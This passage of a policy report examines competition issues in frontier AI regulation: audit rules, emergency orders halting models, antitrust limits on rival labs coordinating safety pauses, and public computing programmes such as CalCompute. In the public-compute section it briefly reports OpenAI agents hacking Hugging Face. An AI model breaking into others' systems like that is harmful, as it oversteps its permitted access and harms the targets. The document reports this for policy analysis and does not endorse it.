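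The International Center for Law & Economics wants agencies to estimate how AI rules would affect market entry and competition. It also wants Congress to override conflicting state laws on AI development, a step many safety advocates oppose. The estimates make sense even for people who favour strict rules, as long as agencies also estimate the safety benefits.

In a hypothetical case, a safety regulator proposes that every large developer undergo four full audits a year by a firm with at least three years' experience auditing frontier models. It sends the draft to the competition authority, which has 45 days to reply.

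The competition authority finds that only two auditing firms qualify and each charges $4 million per audit, so the rule would cost a developer $16 million a year. It then studies eight smaller companies that are deciding whether to grow into the large tier. From their business plans, it estimates their yearly profits in that tier, before audit costs, at $3 million, $6 million, $9 million, $14 million, $20 million, $30 million, $45 million and $60 million. A company won't grow if the audits would cost more than this profit, so the draft would deter four of the eight.

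The authority suggests one full audit a year, plus three shorter checks of the developer's records at $500,000 each. It would also replace the experience requirement with a test of competence. Seven auditing firms could pass, and the authority expects the extra competition to cut the price of a full audit to $3 million.

| | Draft rule | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Full audits a year | 4 | 1 |
| Record checks a year | 0 | 3 |
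| Qualified auditing firms | 2 | 7 |
| Yearly cost per developer | $16 million | $4.5 million |
| Companies deterred, out of 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Average time to find a lapse that appears in the records | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Average time to find a lapse that only a full audit reveals | 1.5 months | 6 months |

The alternative is much better for challengers but somewhat worse for safety, because some lapses would go unnoticed for longer. The safety regulator could respond by adding a full audit before each major release. In a year with one release, that would raise the cost to $7.5 million and deter two companies instead of one.

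These estimates are rough, and companies have a reason to exaggerate how much a rule would hurt them. If the eight companies' true profits were twice the estimates, the draft would deter two of them from entering and the alternative would deter none. The alternative's advantage would then shrink from three companies to two.

The safety regulator should make the final decision on each rule, since it is responsible if something goes wrong. It should have to publish the competition authority's advice and explain any decision to reject it. If the authority misses its deadline, the rule should go ahead. The first FRONTIER Act regulations would be due within 180 days of enactment, so a review without a deadline could easily delay them.

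Competition officials can't judge from a consultation document whether a rival's product would make a model less safe, so a joint team could include a few of the safety regulator's engineers for such cases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has done something similar internally. One of its officials told the Department of Justice workshop that it has added technologists to its teams to help find violations and design remedies.

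### Giving one agency both duties

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect data from surveillance and theft.

Ramzanali and Lenhart use the term "regulatory debt" for the problems that build up when governments handle new technology with laws written for something else. AI companies train their models on data from websites and data brokers, use cloud infrastructure, and reach customers through search engines, browsers and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the United States never properly regulated those markets. They write that rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary but would leave the wider problems of market power in place.

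Ramzanali and Lenhart's agency would have a broader job than the bodies AI executives have proposed. The Next Web reported that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all want a single body that would set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to dangerous models. Hassabis would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees US brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress under the supervision of a government agency, so an AI version without that support would be weaker.

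David George, a partner at the start-up investor Andreessen Horowitz, told the Department of Justice workshop that the compliance costs created by new agencies favour large technology companies. But those costs depend more on what the law requires than on how many agencies enforce it. Dealing with one agency might cost a challenger less than dealing with two that ask for the same documents.

The AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* raises the practical question of how a new agency would work with existing ones when AI has uses across the economy. If the FTC kept its antitrust powers, an AI company could face two competition regulators with different views. If it lost those powers for AI, the new agency would have to rebuild expertise the FTC already has.

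A single agency also has to settle conflicts between its two duties, and it can do so privately, whereas the public can read both arguments when separate bodies disagree about an audit rule. Incumbents would have only one agency to lobby. On the other hand, staff could share evidence without needing a legal gateway between agencies, and the agency couldn't dismiss competition as someone else's job. The FCA, which has duties both to protect consumers and to promote competition in financial services, shows that the arrangement can work.

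Ramzanali and Lenhart are right that a frontier safety law can't deal with market power in cloud computing or app stores. But a new agency would take years to establish, whereas Congress could add a consultation duty to the FRONTIER Act now. That duty would also give the agencies useful practice for a later merger.

### Orders that stop a model

An order that stops a dangerous model can also remove a competitor from the market. In June 2026, the US government held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and the White House reportedly pressured OpenAI. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential action less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary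 rulemaking.

Informal talks leave little for a court or a competitor to check, and a challenger with fewer contacts in Washington might have waited longer for its restrictions to end. Nothing in these accounts suggests that officials wanted to help a rival company.

The FRONTIER Act would replace such talks with a formal procedure. If the Secretary of Commerce preliminarily determines that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed if the Secretary makes new findings. The Secretary is required to consult only the Under Secretary,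 whom the Secretary appoints and may overrule.

An order like this would probably hurt a challenger more than an incumbent, because a challenger may have only one model to sell. If that model earned $450 million a year, a 45-day provisional order would cost the company about $55 million in revenue. If a final order followed and lasted the full 90 days, the total loss would be about $166 million, and some customers would not return.

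The bill also provides too little court review. A developer can't challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issues a final one, except by arguing that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse instead, no court will decide whether it was justified. An official could use this to keep a company's model off the market during an important launch. Congress should let the developer challenge the order in court after the hearing, even if the order has expired.

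Under Anthropic's leaked draft, as Hashim describes it, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

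| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When a court is involved | After a final order | Before any order |
| How the court treats the government's view | Overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | No deference |
| Where competition could count | Nowhere specifically | As part of the harm to users or the public |

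The leaked draft gives a challenger better protection against an unfair order, though the challenger would have to pay for the court case. It is much worse for safety when the danger is urgent, because a model could do serious damage while the case is in court. The House bill's short provisional order is the better starting point, provided a court can review it promptly.

The House bill would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That should discourage informal pressure. But it might not have prevented the June action against Anthropic, because officials could have said they were acting on another national security ground.

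### Adding a competition check without delaying an order

A competition authority should have no say in whether a model is dangerous and no power to delay an emergency order, but it can advise on how broad the order should be and how long it should last. The Secretary must already send Congress a copy of the order within three days, and could send one to the FTC and the Antitrust Division at the same time.

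The authority could then have 20 days to say whether a narrower order would do less harm to competition, and the Secretary would judge whether that order was safe enough. The House bill lets the Secretary restrict particular users, uses or means of access instead of the whole model. If the danger came from a model's ability to run cyberattacks, for example, the Secretary might only need to block its coding tools for customers the developer hadn't vetted. The authority could also point out that a rival's model with similar abilities was still on sale, which might mean the Secretary should restrict both or neither.

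This advice would arrive before a 45-day provisional order expired, in time to influence the final order. The Secretary should ask for new advice before each 90-day renewal, because the damage to competition grows with time. Many customers will still be waiting for the model to return after six weeks, but most will have signed contracts with another provider by six months.

The authority should also consider companies that build on the suspended model. An order extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. If the original developer had published the weights, dozens of start-ups might not know whether they could keep selling their products. The Secretary could reduce the harm by stating which versions are dangerous and which are not.

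Competitors may also try to start the process, since the bill lets anyone, including a developer's rivals, report a critical safety incident confidentially. Officials shouldn't ignore such reports, because rivals are often among the first to understand a technical failure. But they should record which competitors supplied evidence and share that record with the competition authority, which has more experience of companies that use regulators against each other.

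## Deciding when rival developers may coordinate on safety

Competition law generally requires rivals to make commercial decisions independently, but frontier developers sometimes have good safety reasons to work together. For example, a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a developer that discovers one should warn its rivals. A developer that wants to hold back a risky model may also be unwilling to do so unless its rivals do the same.

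The leading companies already cooperate to some extent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Because nearly all of these companies are incumbents, whoever drafts the law has to decide how much the companies may coordinate and what challengers are entitled to know about it.

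### What US antitrust law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate it.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, and courts condemn these without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that an agreement to pause AI development looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

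Sharing threat information is a much easier case. If a developer tells its rivals about a jailbreak, each of them can fix its model and still release whatever it likes, so customers lose nothing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Congress exempted it the following year. Problems arise mainly when a warning includes unnecessary commercial details, such as the release date of the next model.

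An agreed delay is harder to defend because it works by keeping a product from customers. Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to frontier developers, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products, but a company's lawyers can't rely on that.

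The risk also depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause similar models until someone finds a way to reduce the danger.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, on Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
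| Each developer has a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| The developers formally agree to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |

For a pause to be effective, companies need clear commitments, a way to check on each other and consequences for cheating. These features also make the pause risky in court, because they help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

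Companies that lose an antitrust suit must pay three times the plaintiffs' actual loss. If companies agreed to a delay that cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for six months, the subscribers would lose $60 million and the companies would owe $180 million. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal government thinks of the agreement.

### Existing ways to get reassurance

In 2000, the two federal agencies issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included a safety zone for most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. This zone would have helped a group of challengers more than the leading AI companies, whose combined share is much larger. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them.

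On 23 February 2026, the US antitrust agencies asked the public whether to issue new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A former general counsel of the FTC, writing for the Mercatus Center, called the inquiry timely and welcome. Felstead reports that several submissions asked for protection for safety work between AI developers. He would like new guidelines to say when a pause in AI development would qualify for the rule of reason.

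Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review of a specific plan, and the department will say whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. An answer can take months, which is too long for a newly discovered security flaw. The agencies can move faster, and during the COVID-19 pandemic they promised to answer public-health requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. But even a favourable letter doesn't stop customers or states from suing.

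The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives somewhat stronger protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures. If the members notify both agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, the Act also limits damages to the actual loss, which in the earlier example would be $60 million instead of $180 million. The agencies publish the members' names and the general subject of the venture.

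This could work well for a joint laboratory that tests models for dangerous capabilities. It probably wouldn't cover an agreement to slow development, because the act generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research. It also suits a permanent organisation better than an urgent conversation between a few engineers.

Lawyers disagree about how much of a problem the current law is. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Felstead had written in Lawfare in March that even a perceived risk can deter cautious companies. Both may be right, since a company with a good legal case may still not want to spend years proving it. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, probably didn't reassure companies in April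 when he said he wanted to make sure they "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One wanted prompt answers to business review requests and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The contributors are anonymous and the Chamber doesn't say how many there were, so this is a collection of informed opinions rather than a survey. Their general opposition to an exemption is more notable, though, because the Chamber represents businesses.

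### The Schiff-Banks bill

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced S. 5105, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Banks's office presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). Its supporters include Google, the safety groups Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Gale Slater of the think tank American Compass. According to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill at one stage of the negotiations.

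The Schiff-Banks bill would let companies share information or help each other, and also agree to delay or limit AI, in order to reduce any of these risks:

- theft, copying or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by companies they control
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
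- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, restrict or shut down an AI system
- self-improvement by AI that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

This is a reasonable list of serious dangers, but it doesn't set a minimum probability. Almost any capable model has some potential to help with a cyberweapon. The definition of risk will therefore exclude very little, and whether rivals may coordinate will depend mostly on the rules on purpose and proof.

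Companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, and no more than an insubstantial part of the action may serve another aim. This test is strict because safety measures often have commercial benefits too. If two rivals agreed to postpone training runs and each saved $200 million, they would have to show that the saving was a side effect, and internal emails celebrating it would weaken their case.

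**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defence, so companies that are sued have to prove that they probably acted in good faith and only for the purpose the bill allows. This protects competition much better than making the plaintiff prove a bad motive, since the companies hold most of the evidence. However, an honest company can still face a long and expensive case.

**Controls on shared information.** A company that receives information or help may use it only for AI security and must have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. For example, it could give details of an attack to its security engineers but not its sales team.

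Before an agreed delay or limit takes effect, the companies must tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they are addressing and how far the restriction goes. They don't need approval or a reply, so they could file the notice and start the delay on the same day. The bill doesn't require them to submit evidence of the danger or set an end date. It also lets them agree to limit "testing, or evaluation", which could be sensible for a dangerous experiment but is odd to allow in general.

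A summary of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* from Senator Adam Schiff's office says that companies must give notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill itself requires notice only for agreed delays and limits. The narrower requirement is sensible because it lets companies share urgent warnings without giving notice first, but readers of the summary will expect more oversight than the bill provides.

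**Confidentiality.** The Justice Department must keep the notice secret from the public and may use it only when seeking an injunction. This appears to prevent it from sharing the notice with the FTC, a state attorney general or the safety officials who could judge whether the danger is real. A challenger might not find out that its largest rivals had made an agreement.

**Injunctions.** The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies fail to prove that safety was their purpose, or if the agreement is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. The bill doesn't let a court weigh the safety benefit against the harm to competition. If a delay reduced the risk of a cyberattack very slightly and cost customers $5 billion, the companies could keep it in place as long as they proved that purpose.

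### What the ban on price-fixing leaves open

Section 3(d)(1) of the bill prohibits price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts, but it applies only to subsection (a)(1), which covers sharing information and help. The bill has no similar list for agreements to delay or limit AI, which fall under subsection (a)(2). Banks's office says the bill "explicitly prohibits" the four practices, but this is true only for subsection (a)(1).

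This doesn't make price-fixing legal. A plain agreement to charge $40 a month isn't a delay or limit on AI, so it gets no protection from either subsection. The difficulty is with restrictions that reduce a real danger and also divide customers or exclude a rival. These hypothetical agreements show how the gap might matter:

| Agreement between incumbents | Argument for protection | Probable result |
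|---|---|---|
| Raise prices so that fewer people use a risky feature | It limits "use" | The defence should fail, because higher prices also bring profit |
| One holds back its biology model and the other its coding agent | It limits "release" of two dangerous models | The defence could succeed, although each company gets a market to itself |
| Refuse model access to start-ups without approved safeguards | It limits "deployment" and "use" | The defence could succeed, although the effect is a boycott |
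| Exchange cost forecasts to decide how long a delay should last | The figures are part of the agreement | Unclear, since the ban covers information sharing but not agreed delays |

The companies would still have to prove in each case that safety was their only purpose, and courts would probably be suspicious. But their lawyers could argue that Congress listed the forbidden conduct for information sharing and deliberately included no such list for delays. A challenger that lost access to a model might go out of business before a court rejected that argument.

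Simply extending the ban to the whole of subsection (a) might go too far, because courts often treat an agreement to limit output as a form of price-fixing, and every agreed delay limits output. A better version would apply the ban to both subsections but add that a delay is not price-fixing merely because it temporarily reduces supply. It should also forbid any agreement that assigns customers or products to particular companies, and any joint refusal to supply a challenger that meets published safety conditions.

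The bill's rules on unauthorised access deserve similar care. They cover systematic questioning of a model to copy its abilities, whether or not the questioner is foreign. According to Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Sharing information about such accounts is useful because the same people will probably try another developer next. However, incumbents could also use this information against an American start-up that had only broken their terms of service. Account holders should get notice and a quick way to appeal unless this would help an attacker.

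### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

Five days after the senators introduced their bill, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI if that became necessary. The letter initially had 1,134 signatories (Stan, 2026) and soon had more than 1,200 (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

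On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments finally seek a global arrangement. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him asking the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman welcomed federal safety requirements the same day but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

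Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions worth less. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for regulation.

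Public support for the same idea from several executives is weak evidence that they agreed to delay anything, and US law generally protects companies that jointly lobby for legislation. But the case shows that the companies still face legal risk, and it gives them a reason to keep future discussions private, which would be bad for everyone else.

Washington was not receptive to an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies, according to Huamani. President Trump rejected calls for regulation and asked why AI leaders wanted rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His administration also accused them of "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. These two criticisms seem to conflict, since rules that bankrupted the companies would not protect them from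 competition.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) put more emphasis on legislation and listed five principles, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarises the main proposals as independent audits, a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps build the next one, and government power to block training or releases. David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture.

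Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August. In a post archived by The Code, he wrote that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". Arithmetic supports his claim, at least at first. Suppose an incumbent and a challenger each take six months to build a new generation of models, and the challenger is one generation behind. If only the incumbent has to wait an extra 90 days per generation, it will build two generations in the next 18 months, while the challenger will build three and draw level.

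But that result depends on who writes the rule. If the incumbents agree on the rule privately, they can choose a definition of "frontier" that includes the challenger, or end the delay just before the challenger catches up. They would also save money on research while still selling their current models. Sacks's accusation is therefore more convincing against a private agreement than against a public law whose limits apply only to the leaders.

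Hanley and Rao (2026), of the Open Markets Institute, wrote the best-known reply from antimonopoly advocates. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* treats the companies' request for an exemption as a ruse, but it proposes a structure for safety talks until there is "real leadership" in Washington. Hanley and Rao thus agree with Altman that work can begin without an exemption, which shifts the disagreement from whether companies may talk to the conditions under which they do so.

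Sensible conditions for talks under existing law would be fairly inexpensive to meet. An independent lawyer could attend every meeting and stop any discussion of prices, customers or release plans. The companies could publish the agenda and a summary, and let challengers join on equal terms. Each company would then decide for itself what to release. These conditions would not make an agreed slowdown legal, but they would reduce the risk that talks about threats and testing would lead to one.

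### Comparing four designs

Legislators can leave the law unchanged, ask the agencies for guidance, create a defence like the one in the Schiff-Banks bill, or have the government set limits itself. These options differ most in whether challengers have a say, who knows what the companies agreed to, and how the arrangement ends.

| Design | Do challengers take part? | Who sees the terms? | When does it end? |
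|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Only if invited | The companies, unless someone sues | When the companies decide |
| Agency guidance | Agencies can make open membership a condition | The agencies and usually the public, if companies ask for a business review | When the companies decide, or when the agencies object |
| Notice and a defence (S. 5105) | No right to take part | The companies and the Justice Department | No fixed date |
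| Government-ordered limits | They can comment on the proposal | Everyone, apart from sensitive details | On a date in the law or order |

Keeping the current law is a reasonable option because companies can already warn each other about most threats, fund outside research, delay their own models and ask Congress for common rules. The main drawback is that a formal agreement to pause would remain legally very risky. If competition is pushing companies to release models too early, each company that stops would still have to hope that its rivals stop too.

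Guidance would give companies more confidence to share information, and the agencies could write it without waiting for Congress. They could, for instance, promise to answer urgent safety questions within seven days, as they did in the pandemic. One of the Chamber's contributors preferred guidance partly because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it. That is also its main weakness for a company planning a long-term project, as the sudden withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines showed.

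A statutory defence is more durable and can protect companies from private lawsuits, which guidance can't. It suits information sharing well. For agreed delays, the Schiff-Banks bill would need several changes:

- a waiting period of ten days before a delay begins, with an exception for emergencies
- copies of the notice for the FTC and the government's AI testers
- a public summary naming the companies, the risk and the restriction
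- a right for challengers to object and to see safety information that affects their models
- an automatic end after 60 days, with one extension if the Justice Department approves it
- a sunset date for the whole exemption, such as five years after enactment

These changes would make a false safety claim much harder to sustain. They would also make it harder to keep a dangerous flaw secret, so the public summary should leave out technical details until the companies have fixed it. Ten days could be too long if a model was already helping attackers, so the emergency exception would let the companies act immediately, but they would have to justify the delay within a few days.

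Felstead considers a legal duty the cleanest solution, although he doesn't expect Congress to enact one soon. If a statute required developers to stop work on models that crossed a specified capability threshold, each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. The companies wouldn't need to exchange release plans or check up on each other, because they would report to the regulator. Challengers could see and comment on the rule in advance, and they would have to comply only if their models reached the threshold.

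This approach relies heavily on the government's judgement. Officials may act too slowly or choose a bad threshold, and the leading companies will lobby them. The procedural protections suggested earlier for orders that stop a single model would be at least as important for a limit on the whole frontier. The limit should also end automatically unless the regulator publishes new reasons for keeping it.

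A government limit doesn't protect companies that agree among themselves to go beyond it. Suppose a law requires a 60-day wait before a new model can help build the next one, and three incumbents agree to wait 90. The law would protect them for the first 60 days, but the extra 30 would still be a private agreement. A company that wanted to wait longer could do so alone or ask the regulator to change the rule for everyone.

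The best approach is probably to combine a statutory defence for sharing threat information with a public legal limit on any coordinated slowdown. Developers need to share threat warnings quickly, and doing so does little harm to competition, so requiring approval for each warning would be counterproductive. A slowdown affects every customer and challenger, who shouldn't have to trust a few large companies to set its length. If Congress won't create such a limit, a short, published and approved delay would be an acceptable substitute in an emergency.

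A US exemption wouldn't protect a delay that affected European customers, because EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, though the guidance doesn't bind national courts, so the claim in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a waiver is slightly too strong. Developers outside the United States and Europe might not join the delay. The law should therefore let the regulator shorten it if foreign rivals are catching up without taking similar precautions.

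## Adding public computing capacity to a safety law

Safety researchers and challengers both need large numbers of AI chips, and incumbents usually get them first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own huge data centres, and each also builds frontier models or has invested in a company that does. Other leading developers reserve capacity years ahead. A university group that wants 500 chips for a month can rent only what is left, at the market price.

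Some legislators want safety laws to include public compute, computing capacity that government owns or funds for researchers, public bodies or smaller firms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California's legislators, gives the safety argument that universities normally study whether new technology is safe but don't have enough computing power to work at the scale of the large developers. The competition argument is that exempting a start-up from audits doesn't help it much if it can't get chips.

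### What the chips are for

Safety testing needs the least hardware, and some of it needs none. Outside testers can't run OpenAI's closed models on a public cluster, because OpenAI keeps the weights. They pay for access by the token instead, so public support for them has to include money for tokens.

Public compute is useful for work such as testing models with published weights or analysing incident records. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR used a model from the same family as the one in the attack. With public compute, it could have done some of the analysis with another company's open model, though that model might have been less capable.

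Academic research involves hundreds of smaller projects, and the researchers should publish their results. Start-ups need larger grants and will want to keep their work secret. To build a publicly owned frontier model, one team would occupy thousands of chips for months while everyone else waited.

### The cost of a frontier training run

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. A well-run job gets about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. A model at the US threshold therefore takes

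10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

On 10,000 chips, that is 289 days. The run would cost $139 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, or $208 million at $3. Nvidia's newer B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, so at the same 40% of peak the run would need 31 million chip-hours, or 129 days on 10,000 chips. It would be cheaper than using H100s at $2 an hour as long as B200s rented for less than $4.50 an hour.

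These figures cover only the final run. If experiments and failed attempts used three times as much computation as the final run, the total cost at $2 an hour would be about $556 million, excluding staff.

The next table applies the $2 price to four invented programmes, each lasting a year.

| Aim | Example | Chip-hours | Cost | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 20 investigations at $400,000 each | Up to 4 million | $8 million | Vetted evaluators, partly through tokens |
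| Academic research | 500 projects | 5 million | $10 million | Researchers who agree to publish |
| Start-up support | 50 companies | 10 million | $20 million | Small firms, in confidence and for a limited time |
| Public frontier model | One final run of 10^26 operations | 69 million | $139 million | One team |

Each start-up in this example would get 200,000 chip-hours, enough for about 2.9 × 10^23 operations. That is plenty for adapting an open model, but it is only about 0.3% of the US threshold. A programme of this size would help companies that build on other people's models, but it would not produce a new frontier developer.

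A useful public model can be much smaller. Apertus, which Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula given earlier, that took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost roughly $9 million at $2 an hour. Costs also fall over time. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, matching a $139 million model a year later would cost about $23 million, but only if the public team knows the better methods. It often won't, because leading developers keep many of them secret.

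Even a run costing the full $139 million is a small expense for an incumbent. It equals 1.4% of the $10 billion in AI spending over three years at which the FRONTIER Act's top tier starts. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, and the largest firms have raised their budgets since.

### CalCompute

California has twice tried to create public computing capacity through a frontier AI bill. The vetoed SB 1047 included a finding that computing power should be accessible to academics and start-ups as well as large companies (AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces the text). According to the California Legislature's summary, a consortium would have designed a public cloud cluster called CalCompute and reported by 1 January 2026, but only if a budget act funded the work.

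SB 53 revived the plan in 2025, alongside its duties on developers, and moved the deadline to 1 January 2027. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the consortium 14 unpaid members:

- four from universities and national laboratories, and four technical experts, whom the Secretary of Government Operations appoints
- three from labour organisations, whom the Speaker of the Assembly appoints
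- three from consumer, ethics and other public interest groups, whom the Senate Rules Committee appoints

The law reserves no seat for start-ups on the consortium planning CalCompute, although one of CalCompute's purposes is to expand access to computing. The consortium must report to the legislature on what computing California already has, what CalCompute would cost, who might pay for it, and how to choose its users. It dissolves once it has submitted the report. The state must fully own and host CalCompute, preferably within the University of California, and employ people to run it and help its users.

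None of this takes effect until the legislature appropriates money for it. SB 53 did not create the CalCompute cluster, and without funding it did not create the consortium either, although the Economic Security Project said in a press release that the law "creates CalCompute".

The Government Operations Agency estimated that the planning work would cost $2.5 million, but the state didn't provide the money. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that officials left CalCompute out of the budget during a review in May 2026. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May lists five items for the agency, none about CalCompute. That month the UC CalCompute Coalition was collecting nominations for 14 seats, although nobody had the power to fill them.

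An independent non-profit, also called CalCompute, then formed a consortium itself, with the agency's approval. The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and expects to finish its report by 1 January. The non-profit has asked donors for $3,700 to pay for language models and $10,000 to rent computing power, a total of about 0.5% of the agency's estimate.

The volunteers may well write a good report, but the Speaker and the Senate committee have not chosen anyone to represent workers or consumers, as SB 53 intended them to. The entry in the State of California's register of official reports, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still lists the January deadline and, as of August, showed that nothing had been filed.

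The agency returned to the idea in a report of 16 November, which recommended a publicly owned and operated CalCompute where independent researchers could test advanced AI systems, according to StateScoop. Daniel Romo, the volunteer consortium's director, supports this but calls safety oversight "such a small aspect" of what communities need. He wants universities, non-profits and community groups to have affordable computing and more say over AI. The two goals are compatible, but the agency's could be met with a few hundred chips and a budget for tokens, while Romo's would need far more of both. The legislature should decide which goal it wants to fund before it asks for a cost estimate.

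### Larger programmes elsewhere

New York, the federal government and the EU have all gone further than California, without attaching public compute to a frontier safety law.

| Programme | Money | Hardware | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI (New York) | More than $500 million, public and private, by 2025 | About 100 H100 chips at first, then a few hundred newer ones | Researchers at member institutions |
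| National AI Research Resource (US) | $2.6 billion over six years proposed in 2023; only a pilot followed | Federal supercomputers and companies' donated credits | US researchers and educators |
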